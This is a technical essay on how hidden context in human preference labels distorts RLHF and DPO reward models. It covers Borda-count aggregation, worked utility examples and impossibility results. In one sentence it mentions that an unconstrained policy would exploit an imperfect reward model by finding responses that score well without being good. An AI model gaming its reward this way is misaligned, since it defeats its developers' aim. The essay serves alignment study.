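# Hidden context in human preference data and risk-sensitive alignment without additional labelling

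## Preference labels and the information a reward model never sees

Preference learning trains an AI system on comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one, and the choice becomes a preference label in a dataset. Chatbot developers rely on such labels because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

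A preference label records which response a person preferred, but not who that person was, which instructions they had read, how tired they were or what they overlooked. All of these can change the choice. They are examples of hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but is not available to the model that learns from it. Hidden context matters for safety because a few labellers may have had good reason to fear a response that most of them liked. A developer who has only the labels must infer the missing information to build a system that avoids responses that would be judged badly in some unrecorded context.

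### From labels to a trained model

Most training on preference labels follows a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it in three phases. The developer first fine-tunes a language model on good example responses. That model then generates pairs of responses to many prompts, people label the pairs, and the developer fits a reward model to the labels. The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, a score for how good a response is. In the last phase, reinforcement learning adjusts the original language model, now called the policy, so that it produces responses with high scores:

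$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(x,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ a response, $r$ the reward model's score and $\pi$ the policy. The second term penalises the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include it because the reward model is imperfect, and an unconstrained policy would find responses that score well without being good. No human judges anything in this phase, so the policy cannot learn what the reward model failed to pick up from the labels.

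Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly to raise the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It keeps the same assumption about how people choose, so hidden context remains a problem.

That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a utility, a number for how good the response is, and makes the chance of preferring $a$ to $b$ depend only on the difference between their utilities:

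$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(a)-u(b))}}$$

Suppose $u(a)=2$ and $u(b)=1$. The difference is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so about 73 labels in 100 should favour $a$. Training reverses this calculation by finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable. If 73 labels favour $a$ and 27 favour $b$, those scores differ by about 1. The formula uses only the difference, so scores of 12 and 11 would fit just as well, and the absolute level of a reward score has no meaning.

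On the Bradley-Terry account, all annotators share the same utilities, and the other 27 labels are slips, which become rarer as the gap between the responses widens. Liu and colleagues explicitly state the assumption that all annotators follow one preference mechanism. The formula can predict the share of labels well even where this assumption is false, so an accurate forecast that 27% will dissent is no evidence about why they dissent. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked reward models at the AI company Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Models trained only on helpfulness labels gave very accurate probabilities, and those trained on a mixture of two criteria were slightly under-confident.

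### Hidden context, defined

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, replace the single utility $u(a)$ with $u(a,z)$, the utility of response $a$ in context $z$. The context can be a person, a labelling instruction, a mood, or anything else that bears on the choice. It varies from label to label according to some distribution $\mathcal{D}_z$. Within a given context the labeller picks the response with the higher utility, and a tie counts as half a vote each way. The probability that a label favours $a$ over $b$ is then an average over contexts:

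$$p(a,b)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_z}\big[O(a,b,z)\big],\qquad O(a,b,z)=\begin{cases}1 & u(a,z)>u(b,z)\\ \tfrac12 & u(a,z)=u(b,z)\\ 0 & u(a,z)<u(b,z)\end{cases}$$

Unlike in the Bradley-Terry model, where the choice is random even though the utilities are fixed, the utilities here determine the choice (ties aside), and the randomness comes from not knowing $z$. Because the reward model receives the prompt and the response but never $z$, it must combine the contexts into one score for each response. Standard training does this by a voting rule called the Borda count. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on the same work, Hadfield-Menell (2023) gives the example of a developer who assumes that labels on summaries depend only on how good the summaries are, when they may also depend on many things about the annotators.

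Siththaranjan and colleagues list four ways hidden context enters a dataset, one of which is circumstance. If preferences shift with the day of the week or the month and the reward model isn't given the date, the date is hidden context. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a more worrying case, in which long exposure to distressing material changes what labellers reward. They offer a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not measured the effect, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than from ranking chatbot answers. The datasets open to researchers typically contain prompts, responses and labels, often timestamps, and sometimes annotator identities, but they usually lack the labeller's workload, breaks and earlier tasks.

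Mixed labelling criteria are much better documented. Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and marked the more harmful response. Reward models trained mainly on one criterion did much worse than chance on the other, so the two sets of labels conflict. If a developer pools them without tagging each comparison with its criterion, the criterion becomes hidden context. Models trained on the pooled data still learned to favour help on ordinary requests and polite refusal on harmful ones, presumably because a request for help with a bank robbery shows which criterion applies. The problem is concentrated in prompts that don't indicate the criterion. Tags would not remove all the ambiguity, because the researchers let crowdworkers interpret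 "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, and found only about 63% agreement between the crowdworkers' labels and their own.

People also want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets in which several annotators had compared each pair of responses. Setting aside mild differences, annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. Response length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while factual errors and garbled output played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. Some of the conflicts were about safety. For example, when a prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response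 rejected the idea and the other offered suggestions. The researchers inferred the causes from the text, without explanations from the annotators, and agreed with one another only moderately when they coded the same pairs. Still, error seems to account for the smaller share of the disagreements.

The fourth source is noisy or irrational judgement. Suppose a labeller has a settled utility $\mu(a)$ for each response but misjudges it by a random amount $z(a)$ each time, so that $u(a,z)=\mu(a)+z(a)$. The momentary error is then the hidden context. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that some labels come from people who had no preference and answered because the task required it. Using one formula for all four sources is convenient, but it does not distinguish harm from error. A low value of $u(a,z)$ may mean that the response would hurt someone or that someone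 misread it, and a cautious policy ought to give much more weight to the first case.

### A running example: advice on college admissions

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot guides high-school students through college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read something else.

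The figures below are invented for illustration. Let $a$ be an answer that mentions the grant and $b$ the same answer without it, and let $b$ have utility 0 for everyone.

| Context $z$ | Share of students | Utility of mentioning the grant, $u(a,z)$ | Utility of leaving it out, $u(b,z)$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | −1 | 0 | prefers $b$ |
| Low-income | 20% | +20 | 0 | prefers $a$ |

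When a response mentions the grant, a high-income student loses a little time, while a low-income student may learn how to pay for college. The probability that a label favours mentioning the grant is $0.8\times 0+0.2\times 1=0.2$, so four labels in five go against it. Every student reports their own interest correctly, but a Bradley-Terry model would treat the dissenting fifth of labels as errors.

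Income is hidden context here only because the reward model does not receive it. If a student writes in the prompt that her parents cannot afford tuition, the reward model has a good clue to $z$ and can score the answer accordingly. The 80% describes the students who gave labels. If the company's customers are richer than the students it hopes to serve, collecting more labels from the same customers will repeat the imbalance.

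### What "without additional labelling" rules out

The developer in question holds a list of prompts, each with two responses and a mark against the preferred one. Several people may have labelled the same pair, so the developer can know that 20% of labels favour mentioning the grant. Everything else is missing:

- annotator identities, including any code number that would link two labels to the same person;
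- tags for the labelling criterion, such as "helpful" or "harmless";
- repeated questions, where the same person judges the same pair twice;
- new annotation of any kind.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, call data of this sort the anonymous binary channel. "Binary" means that annotators also cannot answer "neither". In their model, some annotators would decline to choose if they could. Because they must choose, they pick either response with equal probability, and their labels look like any others. The developer can still run any computation on the existing text and labels, and add assumptions about how people choose.

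Preference datasets often lack this context because their creators removed it during processing. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers record how strong each preference was, but then dropped comparisons at the weakest level and treated the rest as equal. The public versions of both datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied had contained only combined judgements, and the original release of HelpSteer2 had left out pairs with high disagreement. In cases like these, a developer may recover some of the context without new labelling by asking the people who made the dataset.

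### Spread is not shortage of data

A developer can be unsure about a response's utility because people in different contexts value it differently, or because there are too few labels to estimate it. These causes call for different remedies, and the college example illustrates the difference between them.

The utility of mentioning the grant is either −1 or 20, a difference of 21. With an 80/20 split, its standard deviation across students is $21\times\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2}=8.4$. This spread comes from hidden context, and collecting more labels does not reduce it. More labels do reduce the error in estimating the share of labels that favour the grant. The observed share typically misses the true 20% by about 4 percentage points with 100 independent labels and 0.4 points with 10,000, and the error vanishes with unlimited labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference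 learning (DPL) to represent the spread due to hidden context, not the uncertainty due to limited data. DPL trains a reward model to output a distribution of utilities for each response, and this distribution need not shrink to a single value even with unlimited data.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) makes the same distinction for a pool of annotators. If the annotators are truly split and the model predicts the split correctly, its error is zero. A reward model that predicts 20% support for the grant is exactly right, but the students disagree as much as before.

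Machine-learning researchers usually call uncertainty aleatoric if it lasts and epistemic if more data can remove it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, for which no further information would improve on a forecast of 50%. Hidden context fits neither term exactly. In the college example, more labels of the same kind will not reduce the spread, but giving the reward model each student's income would reduce it to zero within each group.

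*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) attributes "aleatoric" uncertainty in reward models to inconsistent labelling and simulates it by reversing some of the training labels. These reversed labels don't reflect anyone's interests. A reward model's response to them shows that it can detect inconsistency, but not that it can identify a minority that stands to lose.

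## What standard training does with labels from mixed contexts

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the scores learned in standard training rank responses by Borda count, the average probability that a labeller prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative. Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it. A developer who fits a Bradley-Terry model to mixed labels is in effect combining the labellers' preferences by this rule, usually without having chosen it.

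### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of possible responses and $p(a,b)$ the share of labels that favour $a$ over $b$, with $p(a,a)=\tfrac12$. The Borda count of $a$ is

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b).$$

Training assigns each response $a$ a score $\hat u(a)$. The theorem is that $\hat u(a)>\hat u(b)$ exactly when $\mathrm{BC}(a)>\mathrm{BC}(b)$, assuming unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

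The proof starts from the point where training stops. At the minimum of the loss, a small change to any one score brings no improvement, so the derivative with respect to each $\hat u(a)$ is zero. With $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, this condition becomes

$$\sum_{c\in\mathcal{A}}\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(c)\big)=\sum_{c\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,c).$$

The left side is the number of wins the fitted scores predict for $a$ when it is compared once with every response. The right side is its actual number of wins, which is its Borda count times the number of responses. If $\hat u(a)>\hat u(b)$, then $a$ has a better predicted chance than $b$ against every response, because $\sigma$ is increasing. The left side is therefore larger for $a$ than for $b$, and since the two sides are equal, so is the Borda count. By the same reasoning, equal scores give equal Borda counts. Developers often add a penalty on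 large scores, but the result still holds because the penalty adds a term to the left side that also increases with $\hat u(a)$.

The college example has only two responses, so Borda count reduces to majority rule. Mentioning the Pell Grant has a Borda count of $(0.5+0.2)/2=0.35$, and leaving it out has 0.65. Training gives the answer without the grant a score that is higher by $\ln 4$ (about 1.39). But mentioning the grant has an expected utility of $0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times 20=3.2$, compared with 0 for leaving it out.

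### A wrong ranking when every majority is right

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that training can misrank responses even when most labels favour the better response in every pair. Their example has three responses and a context $z$ spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Context | Share | Utility of $a$ | Utility of $b$ | Utility of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z\le 0.6$ | 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| $0.6<z\le 0.9$ | 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
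| $z>0.9$ | 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected utility | | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Response $a$ beats $b$ in 60% of labels and $c$ in 60%, while $b$ beats $c$ in 90%. All three majorities agree with the order of expected utility, which is highest for $a$ and lowest for $c$. The Borda counts are $(0.5+0.6+0.6)/3=0.57$ for $a$, $(0.4+0.5+0.9)/3=0.60$ for $b$ and $(0.4+0.1+0.5)/3=0.33$ for $c$. Training therefore ranks $b$ above $a$, since the wide margin of $b$ over $c$ outweighs its narrower loss to $a$.

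Solving the balance equations for this example gives $b$ a score about 0.15 above $a$, and $a$ a score about 1.03 above $c$. The fitted model therefore predicts that $a$ beats $b$ 46% of the time and $c$ 74% of the time, although $a$ beats each of them 60% of the time in the labels. The predicted rates still add up to the correct total of 1.2 wins.

A bigger reward model would make the same mistake. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of each preference is a difference between two scores, so the log-odds around any triangle of responses must sum to zero. In this example, going from $a$ to $b$ to $c$ and back to $a$ gives $\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}+\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}+\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6}\approx 2.2$. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, use the average square of this sum to measure how far preferences depart from any single set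 of scores. They prove that extra capacity can remove the error caused by a limited model but not the error caused by this mismatch. The mismatch can occur even when the majority preferences give a consistent order, as they do here.

A developer could apply a different voting rule to the same win rates. Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat by a majority, would put $a$ first. It would still leave out the Pell Grant, which only a fifth of labels favour. No rule can recover expected utility from such labels in every case.

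### Ranks count, but strength of preference does not

A second way of writing the Borda count shows what training discards. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_z}\big[F_z\big(u(a,z)\big)\big],$$

where $F_z$ converts a utility into a percentile rank within context $z$. The rank is the share of responses that $a$ beats in that context, with ties, including the tie with itself, counting half. Expected utility is an average of the utilities themselves, $\mathbb{E}_z[u(a,z)]$. Borda count first replaces each utility with a rank, and then averages.

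With three responses, the ranks in any context are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. In the example above, $a$ is one place ahead of $b$ in 60% of contexts, two places behind in 30% and one place behind in 10%. Averaged over contexts, $a$ gains 0.6 places and loses 0.7, so $b$ has the higher average rank. But $a$ has the higher average utility, by 3.2, because it leads $b$ by 7 in the first set of contexts and trails by 3 in the second and 1 in the third. Changing the 10 in the table to 1,000 would not change any rank or label.

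Suppose the utilities of many responses within a context form roughly a bell curve. Percentile ranks then rise steeply in the middle and flatten at both ends, so a response's rank changes little between very good and superb, or between very bad and catastrophic. The flattening at the bottom should worry a cautious developer. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which 90% of people slightly prefer one response, rating it 1 against 0.5 for the alternative, while the other 10% find it offensive and rate it −10 against 0.5. They assume that each annotator type follows a Bradley-Terry model with its own utilities, so even the 90% choose somewhat randomly. The offensive response still wins, with a Borda count of 0.53 to 0.47, although its average utility is −0.1 and the alternative's is 0.5. Changing the −10 to −1,000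 would lower its share of labels by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the theorem by training a model on artificial data. Responses were numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility was simply its number. From 0.8 up, it was either double the number or zero, with equal probability, depending on the hidden context. Expected utility therefore always equals the number, so the best response is 1. But response 1 has a Borda count of 0.55, the same as response 0.45, because it ties for last place in half of contexts. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than expected utility.

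### When mixed contexts do no harm

Training on mixed labels sometimes gives the right order. Let $\bar u(a)$ be the expected utility of $a$ and $\epsilon(a)=u(a,z)-\bar u(a)$ the part that varies with context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores rank responses by expected utility if $\epsilon(a)$ is independent across responses and has the same distribution for all of them. They also assume a mild technical condition, which bell-shaped and uniform noise satisfy, to ensure that even a small advantage in expected utility changes some labels. The result holds because, if $a$ has higher expected utility than $b$ and both have the same noise distribution, $a$ is at least as likely as $b$ to beat any third response and more likely than not to beat $b$.

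Careless slips can fit this description, for example when labellers compare answers of similar length on an uncontroversial subject and misjudge each one separately. A generous mood that makes a labeller value every response more by the same amount is also harmless, because it cancels in each comparison. But many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues documented involved response length. A labeller who prefers length values all long responses more, so the noise in those responses' utilities is not independent. In the college example, the noise also has a different distribution for each response. Leaving out the grant has the same utility for everyone, whereas the utility of mentioning it is 4.2 below its average for high-income students and 16.8 above it for low-income students.

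The condition also makes risk sensitivity irrelevant to the ranking. If utility varies around its expected value in the same way for every response, then any given lower quantile is the expected utility minus a constant, and a cautious ranking is identical to an ordinary one. Caution can change the choice only when responses differ in how much, or in what way, their utility varies across contexts, and in those cases the theorem does not guarantee that standard training gets even the average utility right.

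### DPO and the choice of alternatives

Direct preference optimisation inherits the same voting rule. Shirali and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, DPO raises the probability of responses relative to the reference model in the order of

$$\mathrm{BC}_{\mathcal{D}}(a)=\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[p(a,b)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the developer sampled responses for comparison. A response's rank thus depends on its usual opponents. In their example, two equally common annotator types, A and B, judge three responses:

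| Response | Utility for A | Utility for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| $y_3$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose $y_1$ and $y_2$ appear equally often in the dataset. When $y_3$ makes up 2% of sampled responses, DPO ranks $y_2$ first, in line with the averages. When $y_3$'s share rises to 4%, DPO ranks $y_1$ first, even though nobody's utilities have changed. Response $y_2$ beats $y_1$ in only 50.2% of comparisons, while $y_1$ beats $y_3$ in 57% and $y_2$ beats $y_3$ in 52%. As $y_3$ becomes a more common opponent, $y_1$'s larger margin over it outweighs $y_2$'s slight lead over $y_1$.

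The near-tie makes this example unusually sensitive to small changes, but Shirali and colleagues give another with a wider margin. They start with only $y_1$ and $y_2$, where $y_2$ leads, and then add a third response that both types rate 2 and neither likes best. With equal sampling, this addition gives $y_1$ a Borda count of 0.62 against 0.55 for $y_2$. Randomness in annotators' choices can also change the order. With the utilities in the table and equal sampling, doubling that randomness reverses the order of $y_1$ and $y_2$.

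In ordinary RLHF, a language model writes the candidate responses, so each response is mostly compared against the kinds of responses that model tends to produce. A developer who filters out near-duplicates or raises the sampling temperature changes the mix of comparisons that determines the ranking, as well as the size of the dataset. Collecting more labels doesn't remove the dependence on the response distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which remains even with infinite data and every response covered.

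Borda count can also favour responses that few people really want. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of people who judge summaries. The first type gives long summaries a utility of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second swaps the values for long and short, and the third gives medium summaries 1 and the rest 0. Short and long summaries each have a higher average utility than medium ones, 1.33 against 1, but DPO ranks medium ones first. With Bradley-Terry annotators the margin is tiny, since medium summaries win only 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative. If each type always chose the summary it preferred, medium summaries would win two-thirds. A cautious developer might welcome this result, because medium summaries leave nobody with a utility of 0. That agreement is a coincidence, because in the earlier three-response example Borda count ranks $c$ last,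 even though $c$ has a utility of 2 in every context and so has the best worst case.

To see whether such cases arise with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the American pollster Pew Research Center. They treated groups with different party leanings as annotator types and estimated each group's utilities from how often its members chose each answer. They then simulated pairwise comparisons and checked whether changing how often each answer was sampled could alter the Borda ranking. It could for 306 questions (20%), and for 136 of these the top answer could change. In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough to alter the ranking.

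One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Borda count with equal sampling ranked "not too likely" first, though it was each group's second or third choice. Average utility was highest for "not at all likely". Moving 20% of the sampling probability changed the Borda winner.

These figures show how often a suitable change in sampling exists, not how often a developer would happen to make one. The utilities are estimated from survey answers, and the respondents did not compare chatbot responses. Shirali and colleagues report that Borda count and average utility gave the same ranking for most questions, perhaps because the party groups often answered alike. Types defined by something other than party might disagree more.

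They also tested the problem on Meta's Llama-3-8B language model. They relabelled Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons using three simulated types, who favoured long, short and mid-length text. A reward model trained on the mixed labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as average utility, and DPO did so for 67.4%. When they used only labels on which all three types agreed, the figures rose to 93.9% and 71.7%. Mixing the types therefore lowered agreement with average utility by about four percentage points in each case, and most of DPO's errors had other causes.

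### How much average utility can be lost

A wrong ranking may reduce average utility by a little or a lot. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) bound this loss using distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that the method delivers half the achievable average utility. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person with utilities $u(x)$ and $u(y)$ prefers $x$ with probability $\sigma(k(u(x)-u(y)))$. A larger $k$ makes people more likely to prefer the response with higher utility. At $k=5$, someone comparing a response worth 1 with a response worth 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

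This randomness carries information about strength of feeling, because people who care little choose almost at random and people who care a lot do not. If we rescale the college example so that −1 becomes 0 and 20 becomes 1, then at $k=5$ high-income students vote against the grant only 56% of the time and low-income students vote for it 99% of the time. The grant wins with 55% of labels. At $k=20$ its share drops to 42% and it loses. The bounds below grow with $k$ because choices become less random and carry less of this information. The bounds apply with unlimited data and give the worst case over all possible populations.

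| Method | Policy free to move away from the reference model | Policy must stay close to it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at least about $k$, at most of order $k^2$ | at least exponential in $k$; no limit if the two responses in a pair are sampled in a correlated way |
| Nash learning | about $k/2$ | about $k/2$ |
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about $k/2$ | at least about $k/2$ |

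Nash learning from human feedback aims for a policy whose responses would not lose to any other policy's responses more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues show that its worst-case guarantee is the best possible when each person gives one comparison. The guarantee is still weak, because at $k=5$ the exact lower bound is about 2.5, which means no method can guarantee more than roughly 39% of the best average utility.

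RLHF does much worse once the policy has to stay close to the reference model, as it does in practice. The Borda theorem determines only the order of the scores, but a constrained policy also depends on the gaps between them. The exponential bounds describe populations chosen to make the method fail, so typical losses need not be exponential. Low distortion does not protect a minority, because it concerns only the average. In the original college example, four in five labels go against the grant, so Nash learning would leave it out just as RLHF does.

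### Misreporting, and the case for Borda count

Voting theorists have long known that Borda count can reward people for misstating their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that preference learning has the same weakness. In the three-response example, the labellers in the first 60% of contexts want $a$, but $b$ wins if they label honestly. If they falsely claim to prefer $c$ to $b$, the share of labels favouring $b$ over $c$ falls from 90% to 30%, the Borda count of $b$ drops from 0.60 to 0.40, and $a$ wins with 0.57. $a$ still wins if only slightly more than a tenth of all labellers lie in this way.

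This strategy doesn't work with only two responses, because there is no third option to promote. The low-income students in the college example have already cast the strongest vote they can. Labellers also need a stake in the trained model and some idea of how others will vote, which seems more likely for a company's customers or an organised campaign than for crowdworkers paid by the task. Siththaranjan and colleagues derive the incentive from theory and present no evidence that annotators act on it.

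An advantage of Borda count is that hiding strong preferences also limits the influence of the few people who hold them. Suppose one labeller in a hundred gives a plain answer about evolution a utility of −500, everyone else gives it 2, and a refusal is worth 0 to all. The answer's expected utility is $0.99\times 2-0.01\times 500=-3.02$, so a policy that maximised expected utility would refuse. But the answer wins 99% of labels, so a policy trained on Borda count would give it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. With ranks, the developer also doesn't have to decide whether one person's −500 means the same as another's, as they would with expected utility.

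Shirali and colleagues nevertheless defend average utility as the natural goal for a single policy, because any other weighted average would count some people more than others. They accept that the choice is social and political, and that a policymaker might deliberately give disadvantaged people more weight. A developer with anonymous binary labels cannot easily do this, because the labels from the one person in a hundred who objects to evolution would look the same if the answer had put that person in real danger.

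## Why different values can produce identical labels

Borda count loses information about how much people care, so a developer might look for a cleverer algorithm that recovers expected utility from the same labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this in general. Their example has two responses and two equally common contexts. Response $a$ has utility 0 in both contexts, and the utility of $b$ depends on the population:

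| Population | Utility of $b$ in half of contexts | Utility of $b$ in the other half | Expected utility of $b$ | Labels favouring $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | +3 | −1 | +1 | 50% |
| Pessimistic | +1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

On average, $b$ is better than $a$ in the optimistic population and worse in the pessimistic one. The labels split evenly in both, so any algorithm that always gives the same output for the same data must rank the responses wrongly in one of them. Collecting more labels only makes the developer more certain that the split is 50:50. The standard deviation of $b$'s utility is 2 in both populations, so it can't be used to distinguish them either.

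In statistics, data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of such data would determine it uniquely under stated assumptions. Anonymous binary labels identify the share of people who choose $a$ over $b$, but not which response has the higher expected utility.

### Which response does nobody rank last?

A cautious developer who gives up on utilities and looks only for a response that nobody ranks last cannot always identify one from pairwise comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which half of a population ranks three responses $b, a, c$ from best to worst and the other half ranks them $c, a, b$. Every pair splits 50:50, and $a$ is the only response that nobody ranks last. If the two halves instead rank them $a, b, c$ and $c, b, a$, every pair still splits 50:50, but the only response that nobody ranks last is $b$.

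Some voting rules award points according to rank and add them up over people. With three or more responses, Borda count is essentially the only such rule that a developer can compute from the share of people who prefer each response in each pair. To apply a rule with an extra penalty for last place, the developer would need to know which labels came from the same person.

### Random choices do not reveal enough

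In these examples, people always choose the response they prefer. Real choices are partly random, and that randomness carries some information about how strongly people feel, but not enough to identify the better response.

Suppose 20% of annotators choose $b$ over $a$ 98% of the time, while the other 80% choose it 38% of the time. Since $0.2\times 0.98+0.8\times 0.38=0.5$, the labels split evenly. If each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model, the smaller group values $b$ 3.89 more than $a$, and the larger group values it 0.49 less. Averaged over all annotators, the value of $b$ is 0.39 higher. If we swap $a$ and $b$ in this example, the average value of $a$ is 0.39 higher, but the labels still split evenly.

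Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result to every continuous preference model, meaning any model in which the chance of choosing a response changes without jumps as the utility difference changes. They credit Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang with the Bradley-Terry case. No single algorithm can find the right order even slightly more often than guessing across all populations. This holds even if the number of labels it needs may depend on the responses' average utilities.

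One of their proofs works by dilution, which the college example can illustrate. If we multiply every student's utility for mentioning the Pell Grant by 100 and add enough indifferent students to make the original group 1% of the population, the average utility is still 3.2. But 99% of students now choose at random, so about 49.7% of labels favour the grant. A larger multiplier and proportionally more indifferent students bring the share as close to 50% as one likes.

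The same dilution works for any population and any number of responses. With enough dilution, an algorithm that needs a fixed number of labels for given average utilities will receive labels that look like coin tosses. It would then have to output the correct order more often than chance, whatever that order was. With two responses, it would have to rank $a$ first more than half the time and also $b$ first more than half the time, which is impossible.

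In the diluted populations, a tiny group has enormous stakes. The 98%/38% example shows that the problem can arise without such extremes, at least when annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model.

### Labels do not identify the spread

A developer may not need the exact expected utility. Shirali and colleagues ask whether knowing how much annotator types differ would at least improve DPO. Write $\Delta$ for the utility difference $u(a,z)-u(b,z)$ and $\bar\Delta$ for its average over types. When the types don't differ too much, the share of labels favouring $a$ is roughly

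$$p(a,b)\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_z[\Delta].$$

Standard DPO keeps only the first term. The second term corrects for the curvature of the logistic function $\sigma$, which generally makes the average of people's choice probabilities differ from the choice probability at their average utility. A developer must estimate the variance to use this correction.

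They prove that no M-estimator can do this reliably from anonymous labels, however many there are. An M-estimator picks the answer that minimises a sum of losses, one per data point. Least squares, maximum likelihood, and the usual training of reward models and DPO all work this way. With enough anonymous labels, the average loss for a pair depends on the annotators only through $p(a,b)$. Two populations with the same $p(a,b)$ therefore lead to the same estimate, even if their variances differ.

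A population that Shirali and colleagues use in another proof shows how large the difference can be. One response competes with any number of alternatives, all worth 0 to everyone. If every annotator chooses it two times in three, its utility is 0.69 for everyone, with a standard deviation of zero. If instead half the annotators choose it 29 times in 30 and the other half choose it 11 times in 30, it still wins two-thirds of its comparisons, but its utility is 3.37 for the first half and −0.55 for the second, with a standard deviation of 1.96.

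Every pairwise share in the dataset is the same in both populations. If each label comes from a different, anonymous annotator, those shares determine the distribution of the whole dataset, so no estimator could distinguish the populations from the labels. This is a problem for a cautious developer, because half the people in the divided population would rather not have the response, while nobody in the uniform population objects to it.

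### Utilities have no common zero point

A cautious developer might want to choose the response with the best worst case. Comparisons cannot support this rule even if every label carries its annotator's type. In the optimistic population above, $a$ is worth 0 in both contexts and $b$ is worth 3 or −1, so the worst-case rule chooses $a$. Now add 10 to both utilities in the context where $b$ was worth −1:

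| | Utility of $a$ | Utility of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Context where people prefer $b$ | 0 | 3 |
| Context where people prefer $a$ | 10 | 9 |

The differences within each context are unchanged, so people make the same choices. But the worst case is now 0 for $a$ and 3 for $b$, so the rule selects $b$.

Shirali and colleagues use this freedom to show that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' utilities (plus a constant) ranks responses the same way under every set of utilities that fits the comparisons. This rules out Nash social welfare, which multiplies utilities together, and formulas that take the minimum over types. The result covers formulas that use only a response's own utilities. A developer can avoid the problem by measuring regret, which is how far a response falls short of the best one in the same context. This works because adding a constant to every utility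 in a context does not change regret.

### Three worlds behind one 50:50 split

So far every annotator has had some preference, or has been truly indifferent between two responses of equal utility. Saravanan and colleagues drop utilities altogether and study only the answers that people would give if the form allowed it. For a given pair, an annotator may prefer $a$ (coded +1), prefer $b$ (−1) or give neither answer (0). Each annotator has a stable hidden type $z$, which can stand for values, a reading of the instructions or any other lasting part of the hidden context. Let $m(z)$ be the average answer of type $z$ and $d(z)$ the probability that this type gives neither answer. Three quantities describe the population:

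$$\mu=\mathbb{E}_z[m(z)],\qquad \tau=\mathrm{Var}_z[m(z)],\qquad \alpha=\mathbb{E}_z[d(z)].$$

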